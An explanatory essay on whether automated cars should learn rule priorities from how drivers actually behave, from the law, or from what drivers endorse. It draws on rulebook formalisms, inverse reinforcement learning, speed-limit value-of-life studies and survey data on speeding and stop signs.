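# Should machines copy the priorities people act on or the ones they endorse? Learned rule orderings and the trade between safety, law and speed

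## Rule orderings and where they can come from

A rule ordering is a ranking or weighting of rules that determines which ones take priority when a machine cannot satisfy them all. Automated cars need one because they have to avoid collisions, keep to their lane, respect the speed limit, leave room for cyclists and reach their destination, and these demands often conflict on ordinary streets. Developers can write the ordering by hand, derive it from legislation, or infer it from recordings of people driving. Inferring it is problematic because people often drive differently from how the law requires and from how they say a car should drive.

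At an all-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign, the law requires a full stop even when nobody else is in sight. Most drivers slow down, look and roll on. Reporters for NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five stop-sign junctions. Roughly 24% stopped fully, nearly 71% rolled and 5.5% did not stop at all. The share of full stops is probably even lower at empty junctions, because some of the filmed drivers may have had to wait for cross-traffic. InTrans, a transport research institute at Iowa State University, found that drivers at all-way stops were 7.6 times more likely to make a full or rolling stop when there was a driver on another approach.

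People seem to want machines to follow road rules more strictly than human drivers do. In a survey of 485 Americans reported in *Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022), 47% agreed that drivers sometimes have to break the rules, and 89% agreed that self-driving vehicles should always stick to them, so at least 36% held both views. The questions did not mention stop signs and nobody watched the respondents drive, so applying the results to the driver at the empty junction takes a small leap. An experiment in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) points the same way. In it, 152 British participants read stories in which a vehicle illegally crossed solid white lines to avoid a danger or ease the traffic. They blamed an automated car more than a human driver for the same manoeuvre, and trusted it less.

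A car that learns from the traffic at this junction will roll through, and a car that follows the statute will stop. Many of the drivers who roll through would apparently want the car to stop. Should it learn from what drivers do, what the law requires, or what drivers want it to do?

### Rules as scores on trajectories

Answering that requires a precise way to write down an ordering. Much of the research on automated driving uses one that Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy published in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). In it, a rule is a function that takes a trajectory and returns a violation score of zero or more. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse breach. The trajectory covers the motion of everyone in the scene as well as the car's own, since whether the car hits a cyclist also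 depends on how the cyclist moves.

Scoring a violation with a number, rather than as "broken" or "not broken", separates small violations from large ones. Censi and colleagues use a speed limit of 45 km/h as their example. Under a yes-or-no score, a car that has to exceed the limit for some good reason scores no worse for doing 90. They suggest counting the seconds above the limit, or multiplying those seconds by the largest excess. A car that does 50 km/h for ten seconds scores 10 on the plain count and 50 on the product, while one that does 90 km/h for two seconds scores 2 and 90. The plain count therefore favours the brief burst at 90 and the product favours the long stretch at 50, so the choice of score affects which behaviour is preferred even before the rules are ranked.

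A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority relation between them. One rule may outrank another, the two may tie, or they may be incomparable, meaning that the rulebook does not specify how they rank against each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an incomparable pair.

The ranking of rules then induces a ranking of trajectories. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule r on which x does worse, there is some higher rule r′ on which x does better:

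whenever r(y) < r(x), there is an r′ above r with r′(x) < r′(y).

Censi and colleagues describe a car that comes upon an obstacle too late to stop. Trajectory a stays in the lane and hits the obstacle, while trajectory b swerves across a double solid line and hits nothing. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line. Trajectory b does worse than a only on the line rule and does better on the higher collision rule, so b is at least as good as a. Trajectory a does worse on the collision rule, and no rule ranks above that one to make up for it, so a is not at least as good as b and the car crosses the line.

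They then put an oncoming vehicle in the other lane, so that both trajectories end in a crash, and split the collision rule in two. Avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault now ranks above avoiding those that someone else causes. To test this, they gave their planning software false data showing two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car, which was travelling at 9.5 metres per second (34 km/h) with limited braking. With a single collision rule, scored by expected speed at impact, the planner swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path left more room to brake. With fault ranked on top, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, accepting a harder impact to avoid being at fault. Engineering alone can hardly settle whether avoiding fault should take priority over reducing impact speed.

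A rulebook can also leave a choice undecided. Suppose a stationary vehicle half blocks the lane, and the car can either squeeze past within its lane or cross the lane boundary and leave a proper gap. If the rulebook ranks both lane keeping and clearance above route length but leaves those two incomparable, meaning neither ranked nor tied, then neither manoeuvre beats the other. Adding one priority settles the choice. The car squeezes past if lane keeping comes first and moves out if clearance does. Censi and colleagues see such gaps as an advantage, because a shared specification can fix what matters and leave the rest to manufacturers. But a car on the road has to choose a manoeuvre. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, therefore require that any two rules be either ranked or tied, so somebody or something has to fill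 in the missing priorities before their controller can be used. The controller first looks for a way to satisfy every rule. If it finds none, it relaxes the rules from the lowest priority upwards and keeps each breach as small as it can.

### Strict orders and exchange rates

In the double-line case the order is strict, so no gain on a lower rule can justify any loss on a higher one. Mathematicians call this order lexicographic, because dictionaries sort words by their first letter and then by their second. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) give an example with three rules, in which a trajectory that satisfies only the top rule ranks above one that satisfies only the other two.

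The alternative is to give each rule a weight, multiply its violation score by that weight, and choose the trajectory with the lowest total. The weights determine how much more violation of one rule is acceptable for a given reduction in violation of another.

The empty junction shows how strict orderings differ from weights. Suppose the stop rule scores the lowest speed the car reaches before it enters, in km/h, and a second rule counts the seconds lost. In this invented example, a full stop loses four seconds and scores 0 on the stop rule, while a roll at 8 km/h loses one second and scores 8. If stopping ranks strictly above time, the car stops, and would do so even if it lost an hour. If time ranks strictly above stopping, the car has reason to slow only to avoid a crash. With weights, the car rolls if the three seconds saved count for more than 8 km/h of violation, so a driver who rolls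 is behaving as though each second were worth at least 2.7 km/h of violation. That reading assumes that the driver slowed out of regard for the sign and not just to check for traffic. Having to make such assumptions is one difficulty in inferring an ordering from trips.

A strict order is the limiting case of a weighted sum. In *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli (2024) weight three ranked rules by λ³, λ² and λ. One unit of violation on any rule then adds as much to the total as λ units on the rule below it, and as λ grows without bound, the total comes to rank trajectories exactly as the strict order would. They point out that with ordinary finite weights, a planner can violate a more important rule to better satisfy a less important one. Censi and colleagues allow tied rules to merge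 into a weighted sum, which gives a rulebook that is strict between tiers and allows weighted trade-offs within them.

A moving car always has some chance of a collision, so a strict rule to minimise that chance would keep the car parked. Engineers avoid this with thresholds. Censi and colleagues score clearance as the shortfall below some minimum distance, so any gap wider than the minimum counts as perfect and lower rules can affect the choice. They also suggest learning that minimum from data, to fit the local driving culture, and argue that this can never compromise safety as long as the safety rules stay on top. That may be right about the rule against collisions, but the gap is also a safety margin, and a minimum learned from drivers who squeeze past will be small. Human habits can therefore still influence how the car drives, even with a strict order at the top.

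### Why anyone would learn an ordering

Legislation rarely ranks its own rules, so developers seldom have a legal ranking to copy. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of attempts to put traffic law into machine-readable form, treats many traffic rules as less than absolute, so a driver may have to pick the lesser evil. Legislators also leave some of these choices vague on purpose. Zhang and colleagues mention the British advice to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph. The advice does not settle whether a driver should pull back or go further into the opposite lane if the cyclist moves out halfway through.

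Writing the ordering by hand is a large job. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production software and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for testing automated cars, formalise 19 rules and note that these can be ordered in more than 10^35 ways. Even if the rules are simply ranked from 1 to 19, with no ties or gaps, there are about 10^17 possible rankings. The right order also depends on the situation. For an ambulance on duty, for example, progress may rank above keeping to the correct side of the road. Weights are no easier to set, since Veer and colleagues call them unintuitive to tune, and it is hard to see on what principle an engineer would decide how many km/h over the limit are worth one metre of clearance.

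Rule orderings can also be adjusted using data on human choices. Chang and colleagues started from a hand-made ordering of rule groups and compared it with human choices between pairs of trajectories in 92 traffic scenarios. It agreed with people about 81% of the time. They then let an algorithm reorder the groups for each scenario, with the safety-critical group fixed at the top, and agreement rose to about 86%. Fitting each scenario separately would raise agreement somewhat in any case, so one of the individual changes is more informative. In a scenario where several pedestrians walked close to the car, the original ordering favoured swerving to keep a wider gap, but most of the human judges preferred the car to hold its course. The tuned ordering followed their choices and put predictability above clearance, which lowered the priority of a safety margin. The judges may have been right,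 since it was the pedestrians who had closed the gap.

### Four kinds of priority

Those judges were looking at trajectories, not driving, and the distinction matters. "What people prefer" can mean at least four things.

A revealed priority is the one that best explains what people do. If a driver regularly follows the car in front closely to keep up her speed, her revealed priority is speed over following distance, whatever she thinks of tailgating.

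A stated priority is one that people report when asked. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive in a simulator and later ride as passengers in simulated automated cars, one of which replayed their own driving without their knowledge. The students tended to prefer a style more defensive than their own and to believe that it was theirs. The sample is small, but the study shows how stated and revealed priorities can differ even when people answer honestly.

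An endorsed priority is one that people would stand by after adequate information and reflection. A driver who rolls through an empty junction every morning might defend the habit if asked, then change his mind on learning how easy it is to overlook a cyclist there. Or he might look at the evidence and conclude that a full stop there is pointless. Cameras and questionnaires don't record endorsed priorities directly, and philosophers disagree about how much reflection is enough.

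Finally, a legislature, regulator or other authority can enact a priority. In *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, Feest (1968) watched drivers at stop signs in California, where Section 22450 of the Vehicle Code applied and the official summary for learners called for a "full stop back of the limit line". Being in a hurry is no defence, so the law in effect ranks stopping above saving time.

A developer who has to fill the gaps in a car's ordering can copy the revealed priority from demonstrations, which are recordings of human driving. The case for this is that drivers know things about traffic that nobody has written down, and that other road users expect a car to behave much as human drivers do. Such a car would roll through the empty junction, as some Teslas did until the company withdrew the feature. The developer can instead treat demonstrations as useful but faulty evidence and correct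 what the car learns from them, aiming at the priorities that drivers would endorse. The car might then keep drivers' skill at judging gaps in traffic but drop the rolling stop if they would disown it on reflection.

The remaining option is for legislators, regulators or deliberating members of the public to set the ordering instead of developers. Censi and colleagues, who were developers themselves, wanted this for the priorities that affect safety and liability. They proposed national and even global regulation after an informed public debate, and considered the order of their rule groups open to discussion, except that human safety should come first.

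## How an ordering is inferred from what drivers do

To copy the priorities drivers act on, engineers have to infer from drivers' trips how much weight they give to safety, law and speed. They usually do this with inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behaviour and searches for the score it does well on, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Economists have used a closely related method since the 1970s to infer consumers' preferences from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both traditions and shows that they arrived at the same formula for choice.

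### From recorded trips to weights

For each demonstration, the engineer lists the other trajectories the driver could have taken, then scores these and the actual trajectory on every rule. Progress is also treated as a rule, and its violation score is the number of seconds lost.

Then she needs an assumption about how people choose. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the one that most later work uses. Written with violations instead of rewards, it gives the probability that a driver takes trajectory x as

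P(x) = exp(−Σ w_r · r(x)) / Σ_y exp(−Σ w_r · r(y)).

Here r(x) is the violation score of x on rule r, w_r is the weight of that rule, and the sums inside the brackets run over the rules. The sum over y runs over all the available trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with the same weighted total are equally likely, and each extra unit in the total divides the odds by about 2.7. Drivers in this model sometimes choose badly, but they make worse choices less often.

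The last step is to find the weights that make the recorded trips as probable as possible. A computer adjusts the weights repeatedly, raising the weight on a rule when the model predicts more violation of it than the drivers committed and lowering it when the model predicts less. It stops when the predicted and observed violations match, on average, for every rule.

In the invented stop-sign example, a full stop loses four seconds and a roll at 8 km/h loses one. If three drivers roll for every one who stops, the weights must satisfy exp(3·w_time − 8·w_stop) = 3, and many pairs do. If w_time is 1, a second is worth 4.2 km/h of violation, and if w_time is 0.5, it is worth 10. Adding a junction on a hill, where a full stop loses six seconds, a roll still loses one, and nine drivers roll for every one who stops, gives a second equation, exp(5·w_time − 8·w_stop) = 9. Only one pair satisfies both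 equations, about 0.55 for time and 0.069 for stopping, which makes a second worth 8 km/h of violation. To recover this exchange rate, the engineer needs trips on which obeying the rule loses different amounts of time.

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and could express the fitted weights in seconds, so that a hard turn, for example, is equivalent to some amount of extra driving time. On trips not used in the fitting, the predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72% for a model that assumes everyone takes the fastest route. None of the 22 counts measured rule-breaking, so the study shows that the method can recover trade-offs from driving, but not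 that it can recover a rule ordering.

Fitting weights to what drivers do still involves a good deal of judgement. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) describes a planner for small vehicles that travel in pairs. At each recorded instant the planner generates candidate movements, and the one closest to what the driver did over the next three seconds counts as the driver's choice. The fitted weights gave that choice a typical probability of about 3.5%, compared with 2.3% for equal weights and 0.8% for a random pick. But the drivers were nearly always cruising, so the fit assigned no penalty to standing still. It also ranked candidates at single instants, so it missed effects that build up over a run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides. Several of the weights in the working planner therefore differ from the fitted ones.

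### What the fitted weights assert

No other weights make the recorded trips more probable, given these rules, scores, alternatives and model of choice. This does not mean that drivers make such calculations at junctions, or that they approve of the trade-offs their driving implies.

When an engineer leaves a motive out of the model, its effect ends up in the weights of the rules she included. For example, if the model has no term for the fear of a fine, that fear raises the weight on the stop rule instead, and the model will go on predicting the same caution after the police have left. More generally, Rawat and Rust point out that different reward functions can fit the observed behaviour equally well and still predict different behaviour once circumstances change.

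The random element can also be interpreted in two ways. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust describe, drivers always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see everything they see. In much of machine learning, the same randomness represents imperfect choice. The formula is the same whether a driver who rolls through because he is rushing someone to hospital is taken to have made a mistake or to have acted sensibly on a fact the camera missed.

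Recorded trips also can't determine the weight of a rule that none of them breaks, because raising the weight always improves the fit. The final value then depends on whatever penalty on large weights the engineer has added. Crashes are so rare in ordinary recordings that the trips give little more than a lower limit on the weight for avoiding them. Driving data may therefore be least useful for estimating the most important weight in the ordering.

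A car that uses the weights may also break rules more often than the drivers it learned from, because planners normally take the best-scoring trajectory instead of drawing one at random. Such a car would roll through a stop sign every time in a situation where three in four drivers do.

### One trip, several priorities

Suppose a driver covers 10 km of motorway at 110 km/h where the limit is 100. The trip takes 327 seconds instead of 360, so she saves 33. What can we infer from this about how she ranks time, law and safety?

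Answering requires assuming several things she never said. If an hour is worth $20 to her, the time she saves is worth 18 cents. If this road has 5 deaths per billion kilometres driven at 100 km/h, and the risk of death rises with the fourth power of speed, then driving at 110 raises the risk by 46% (1.1 to the fourth power is 1.46). Over 10 km, that comes to one extra death in 43 million trips. We also have to assume that she knows all this, counts every death equally, and cares about nothing else, including fines, fuel and the law itself. Under these assumptions, 43 million trips like hers save about 390,000 hours and cause one extra death, so speeding is worthwhile to her only if she values avoiding a death at less than about $7.8 million.

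Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It is the total people would pay for many tiny reductions in risk that together prevent one death, not the price of any identifiable person's life. The trip alone sets only an upper limit on it, and changing any of the assumptions changes that limit.

| What changes | Speeding pays if she values avoiding a death below |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $7.8 million |
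| She believes that she saves 60 seconds | $14.4 million |
| She counts only half the deaths | $15.7 million |
| An hour is worth $40 to her | $15.7 million |
| She believes that risk rises with the square of speed | $17.3 million |
| She expects to lose 10 cents a trip in fines | $3.5 million |

A driver who values avoiding a death at $14 million but overestimates the time saved by speeding will therefore speed. Another who values it at $5 million but worries about fines will keep to the limit. Anyone who ranked the two by their driving would conclude that the second cares more about safety, when in fact the first does. The belief about 60 seconds is plausible, since experiments show that people often misjudge how much time speeding saves.

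### Why no strict order fits

A strict order cannot explain the trip. If the limit ranks above progress, a driver who could have done 100 never does 110. In the choice model, the probability of her trip shrinks towards zero as the weight on the limit grows, so a single voluntary trip above the limit is enough to rule this order out. If progress ranks above the limit, she prefers 120 to 110 and 130 to 120, so she should drive as fast as the traffic, the car and any higher rule about crashing allow.

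Neither pattern shows up in traffic. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) scored how well vehicles kept to the speed limit in more than 100,000 twenty-second recordings from six American cities, published by the robotaxi company Waymo. After excluding vehicles below 80% of the limit, which were mostly parked or stuck, they found that drivers stayed within the limit more than 60% of the time. Their score, the limit divided by the speed, rarely fell below 0.75, which is a third above the limit (they give it as 25%). Some of the compliant drivers probably had a slower car in front of them, so the 60% overstates willing obedience, but traffic alone can hardly explain why drivers so rarely went far over the limit.

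In the same recordings, drivers complied less with the recommended following distance than with speed limits. Just over half kept a three-second gap throughout, and about a fifth fell below three quarters of that gap. Bogdoll and colleagues suggest that heavier penalties may explain the better compliance with speed limits. If so, an ordering fitted to these trips would rank a legal limit above a safety margin largely because the police enforce the limit more.

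Two other kinds of ordering can produce moderate speeding. One is a threshold rule, in which excess up to some margin counts as no violation and anything beyond it ranks above progress. Drivers might take the margin from the tolerance band, the range above a limit within which the police normally do not act. The other is an exchange rate. On the assumptions of the worked trip, a driver who can pick any speed v, and who values avoiding a death at V, does best where

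V = 20 · 100⁴ / (4 · d · v⁵),

with d for deaths per kilometre at 100 km/h, here 5 in a billion. Someone who settles on 110 then has a V of about $6.2 million. That is below the $7.8 million limit because she has now turned down 105 as well as 100. A V of $10 million leads to 100 km/h and a V of $4 million to 120, so drivers with quite different priorities end up at similar speeds.

Observing drivers in a hurry would help to distinguish an exchange rate from a fixed threshold. If being late doubles the value of a driver's time, a driver who follows the exchange rate would speed up from 110 to about 126 km/h, while one with a fixed threshold would stay at 110. Most people probably do some of both. An engineer who fits only one kind of ordering will get estimates that look equally precise whether or not that form is right.

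### The states that chose 65 mph

American states once faced the same trade-off. Federal law held them to a 55 mph speed limit from 1974, and in 1987 Congress let them raise it to 65 on rural interstates. Forty did so at once. In *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) reasoned that these states must have valued the hours saved more than the lives lost. The value of the hours saved per life lost is therefore an upper limit on what they would pay to avoid a death.

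Drivers slow down where a road is dangerous, so speed and deaths were almost unrelated in the raw data, and comparing fast roads with slow ones would not have worked. A companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004), explains how they got round this. They followed three types of road from 1982 to 1993 in 21 states that adopted the higher limit and had usable speed records, and in the 7 states that kept the 55 mph limit. States could raise the limit only on rural interstates, so urban interstates and rural arterial roads served as a comparison. They used only the variation in speed that came from the new limit.

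Speeds rose by about 4%, or 2.5 mph, and fatality rates by roughly 35%, which means 125,000 hours were saved per life lost. At the average wage, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of about a third. The figure for the worked trip was 390,000 hours per life, partly because its road is safer and partly because a fourth-power rule predicts 17% more deaths from a 4% rise in speed, half the increase Ashenfelter and Greenstone found.

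The calculation assumes that legislators knew the trade-off and that their votes reflected the wishes of a fairly typical driver. Ashenfelter and Greenstone support this by pointing to a widely circulated 1984 report on the effects of the 55 mph limit and noting that no state reversed its decision. Neither is conclusive, and voters who overestimate the time they save would not ask for a reversal. Strictly speaking, the study also measures a priority that legislators enacted and attributes it to the public.

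The estimates for single states are also very noisy. They run from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas, which makes no sense as a price, to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, and only three of the 21 underlying results are statistically significant. A test could not rule out that the true figure is the same in every state. The average is therefore more reliable than any comparison between states.

Other researchers dispute which effects the calculation should include. Lave and Elias had already objected that evaluations of the 65 mph limit looked only at local effects. The higher limit let highway patrols move officers from the interstates to other roads and other safety work, which may have saved lives there. If it did, the higher limit also made the comparison roads safer, and the 35% estimate is too high. Farmer (2019), in *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*, found that each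 5 mph increase in a state's maximum limit was associated with 8.5% higher fatality rates on interstates and freeways between 1993 and 2017, or about 18% for a 10 mph increase. That figure is not directly comparable with the 35%, because Farmer used the highest limit in each state rather than the limit on each road.

*What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (van Benthem, 2015) points the other way. It compares similar roads within California, Oregon and Washington, which avoids comparing states such as New Jersey and Iowa. It finds 34–60% more fatal accidents after a 10 mph increase, along with more pollution and more fetal deaths near the roads. For the individual driver, going faster was worthwhile at any value of life up to $6.0 million. For society as a whole, the limit was at most $0.9 million, or $2.0 million without the uncertain effects on adult health. The "half the deaths"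 row of the table shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. A machine that learned from these drivers would adopt an exchange rate that leaves out much of the harm to everyone else.

### Preferences and errors

Behaviour alone cannot settle which row of the table a driver belongs to, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's mistakes and biases. Their first theorem holds that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour regardless. Observing more trips would not help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows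 exactly what the person does in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a driver's behaviour makes things worse. A driver who speeds could be perfectly rational and want exactly what she does at each moment. She could also want the exact opposite and fail every time, or want nothing at all. Each of these accounts is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. A believable account is longer because it must also include how far she misjudges time, when she gets impatient and what she forgets, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem because it depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity, and the claim that believable accounts are long is a conjecture with informal support.

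No car designer will seriously consider the possibility that a driver always does the opposite of what she wants. More ordinary explanations of her behavior are harder to rule out, such as that she values life highly but judges time poorly. To choose between these explanations, the engineer has to add assumptions, and several are available.

The choice model assumes that drivers' errors are random and that serious errors are rare. This assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. A driver who overestimates the time saved on every trip will look like someone who puts a high value on time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far real behaviour can depart from each of the common choice models before the inferred rewards become inaccurate. Some newer methods include specific errors in the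 model instead.

Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true odds. In the worked trip, this assumption rules out the driver who expects to save 60 seconds and the one who misjudges how risk rises with speed. Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption, and for speeding it looks wrong. They also describe fixing the reward of one action in each situation in advance. The analyst can then calculate the other rewards if people's beliefs and the weight they give the future are known. If the fixed value is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly even though the calculated rewards are wrong.

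Watching people in different circumstances also helps, as the second junction did. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a well-chosen set of environments can remove all the ambiguity except harmless kinds, such as the choice of scale. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), observing two agents with the same reward but different surroundings or different levels of patience can be enough under certain conditions. But both results assume that the agents choose well by their own standards, which is in doubt here.

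An analyst can also assume what people want and infer from their behaviour what they believe. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game and inferred what they believed about their own serves. A driving study might use a simulator, paying people a known sum for every second saved and deducting a known sum for every crash. Any mistaken beliefs found this way would still have to carry over to real roads, where those values are not stated.

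The inference also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many of these beliefs, since they often agree on when someone is acting irrationally. A stopwatch can show that a driver was wrong about the 60 seconds, but if she counts only the deaths in her own car, measurement can't settle whether that is an oversight the machine should correct or a preference it should copy.

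## How conduct differs from what people say they want, and why

A preference and a mistake can produce the same trip, so an engineer building a machine that copies drivers needs to know how often they drive in ways they would not defend, and why. Drivers' conduct does differ from their stated views, but the usual figures measure the difference less directly than they seem to.

### How often drivers break the rules

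Britain publishes some of the clearest figures on speeding, collected by automatic counters on roads where traffic flows freely (Department for Transport, *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 2025).

| Road and car speed limit | Cars over the limit, 2018 | Cars over the limit, 2024 | Over by more than 10 mph, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph roads | 51% | 43% | 4% |
| Single carriageways, 60 mph | 11% | 9% | 1% |
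| Motorways, 70 mph | 50% | 44% | 7% |

The Department picks stretches without junctions, hills, sharp bends or speed cameras to measure how fast people drive when nothing slows them down. The figures therefore overstate speeding on the network as a whole. They also count vehicles, not people, so a commuter who speeds past the same counter every day appears hundreds of times. On 30 mph roads the average speed was 30 mph, and about nine in ten speeding cars were within 10 mph of the limit.

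The figure for single carriageways is low probably because most drivers there didn't want to exceed the limit, and respect for the law had little to do with it. The average car did 51 mph, well under the limit. At the few counters on 20 mph roads, 76% of cars exceeded the limit. Those sites are mostly on through routes and don't represent quiet residential streets well, but the contrast suggests that compliance depends heavily on how the limit compares with the speed people would choose anyway.

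The American recordings that Bogdoll and colleagues scored, in which drivers stayed within the speed limit more than 60% of the time, have other weaknesses. They sampled each clip once a second and averaged each driver's score over it, so a short burst of speed barely affects the score. They used the three-second gap as a stand-in for a German law that requires enough room to stop, but a driver can fail to keep that gap because someone else has just cut in. Some of the worst distance scores came from detection errors in which two vehicles overlapped. Waymo's own cars recorded all the clips, so a driver stuck behind a cautious test car would have appeared to obey the law.

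Compliance with stop signs is even harder to summarise in one number. NBC Connecticut's count of about one full stop in four comes from one state and a series about reckless driving, and telling a very slow roll from a stop takes judgement. InTrans's finding about traffic on other approaches suggests that many drivers treat the sign as a give-way sign, so any average depends on how busy the junctions were.

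### What drivers say about it

The best-known evidence on attitudes comes from an annual survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity funded by American motoring clubs. The latest edition, *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026), reports answers from 2,699 active drivers questioned in the summer of 2025. About 83% said that people important to them would disapprove of driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway, and 48% had done it at least once in the past 30 days. The figures were 95% and 28% for running a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped safely, and 90% and 37% for driving 10 mph over the limit on a residential street.

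Since 83% of drivers expected disapproval for exceeding the freeway limit by 15 mph and 48% did it, at least 31% (83 plus 48, minus 100) must have done it while expecting disapproval. The same calculation gives at least 23% for running a red light. But "disapprove" here includes "somewhat disapprove". Only 41% expected complete disapproval of the freeway speeding, and it is possible that none of them did it.

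The question also concerns other people's views, and a driver can know that her mother would object but think her mother is wrong. An earlier round of the same survey asked drivers for their own opinion (Claims Journal, 2015). Running red lights was "completely unacceptable" to 73%, and 36% admitted doing it. For driving 10 mph or more over the limit on residential streets, the figures were 65% and 44%. An AAA spokeswoman described this as a prevailing attitude of "do as I say, not as I do", but the published percentages show only that, in each case, at least 9% of drivers both condemned the behavior and admitted it. The true overlap is probably larger, since it would be 9% only if every driver who did not call the behavior completely unacceptable admitted doing it.

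The AAA gap is the difference between two answers drivers gave on the same questionnaire. Nobody observed their driving, and drivers may understate conduct they expect others to dislike. The gap also cannot simply be added to the British counts, which measure conduct in another country and do not record opinions.

Part of the gap disappears once people explain what they mean by speeding. Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Toward Speeding*, surveyed 16,598 American drivers online and asked how fast a car would have to go on four types of road before they would call it speeding, before they would call it dangerous, and before the police would act. The averages were:

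| Road | Limit (mph) | "Speeding" | Police would act | "Dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 25 | 33 | 35 | 44 |
| Arterial | 35 | 45 | 47 | 56 |
| Rural highway | 70 | 80 | 81 | 88 |
| Urban highway | 70 | 78 | 80 | 85 |

About two thirds of these respondents did not count 75 mph in a 70 zone as speeding. A driver who shares their definition can condemn speeding and drive at 75 without contradicting herself, although she is breaking the law.

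Most of them don't want much higher limits. Shown pictures of the roads before learning the actual limits, they would on average have set a limit of 47.9 mph on the arterial road, where they expected 45.8, and 65.2 on the rural highway, where they expected 61.2. Between a fifth and a third, depending on the road, would have set a limit at least 10% above the one they expected. But a preferred limit is not the same as a preferred speed, so these answers don't show that people want traffic to move at roughly the posted speed. For example, somebody who wants traffic to do 75 mph and expects everyone to exceed any limit by 10 mph should ask for a limit of 65.

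Drivers also disagree with one another, which the averages don't show. Steinbach and colleagues sorted drivers into five groups based on their pattern of answers. The strictest group, about 21%, sees speed limits as legitimate safety standards and keeping to them as part of being a responsible person. Another 14% think some speeding may be possible in the right conditions but not worth the danger. The largest of the groups that make allowances, at 26%, thinks both rules and context matter. If people in each group drive the way they say they do, much of the apparent conflict between conduct and opinion comes from differences between drivers.

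### Minutes that speeding does not save

A quarter of the respondents said they often or always speed to arrive sooner, but people are poor judges of how much time going faster saves. In *Decisions among time saving options*, the psychologist Ola Svenson (2008) had people compare two road improvements, one that would raise the average speed from 70 to 110 km/h and another that would raise it from 30 to 40 km/h. They tended to prefer the first as the bigger time-saver, but over 10 km it saves 3.1 minutes, while the second saves 5.

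The time saved over a distance D by going from speed v₁ to speed v₂ is

D · (v₂ − v₁) / (v₁ · v₂).

Svenson proposes that people judge the time saved by the increase as a share of the higher speed, (v₂ − v₁)/v₂, and so leave out the speed they started from. The first improvement is 36% on that measure and the second is 25%, which puts them in the wrong order.

Because this reasoning leaves out the starting speed, the error grows with that speed. Suppose a driver who reasons this way correctly estimates the time saved by speeding up from 60 km/h. Starting from 100, she would overestimate the saving by two thirds, and starting from 30 she would estimate only half of it. On the worked motorway trip, she would expect to save about 55 seconds instead of 33. An engineer who assumed her arithmetic was right would overestimate her value of time by two thirds on the motorway and put it at half its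 true level in town.

So when she is weighing minutes against risk, correcting the error would slow her down on the motorway but might speed her up in town. If she has a deadline, correcting it might slow her down in town too. Eyal Peer (2011), in *The time-saving bias, speed choices and driving behavior*, found that drivers who underestimated the time saved by speeding up from a low speed also overestimated how fast they had to go to arrive on time, and chose needlessly high speeds, sometimes above the limit.

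People misjudge how much time they save by driving faster, even when they are at the wheel. Eriksson, Svenson and Eriksson (2013), in *The time-saving bias*, had people drive a distance in a simulator at a set speed, then drive it again at whatever speed they thought would save exactly three minutes. The bias persisted even though the drivers could feel the time passing. The task is hard because the increase needed depends on the starting speed. Over 20 km, saving three minutes takes an increase from 40 to about 44 km/h, or from 100 to about 133 km/h.

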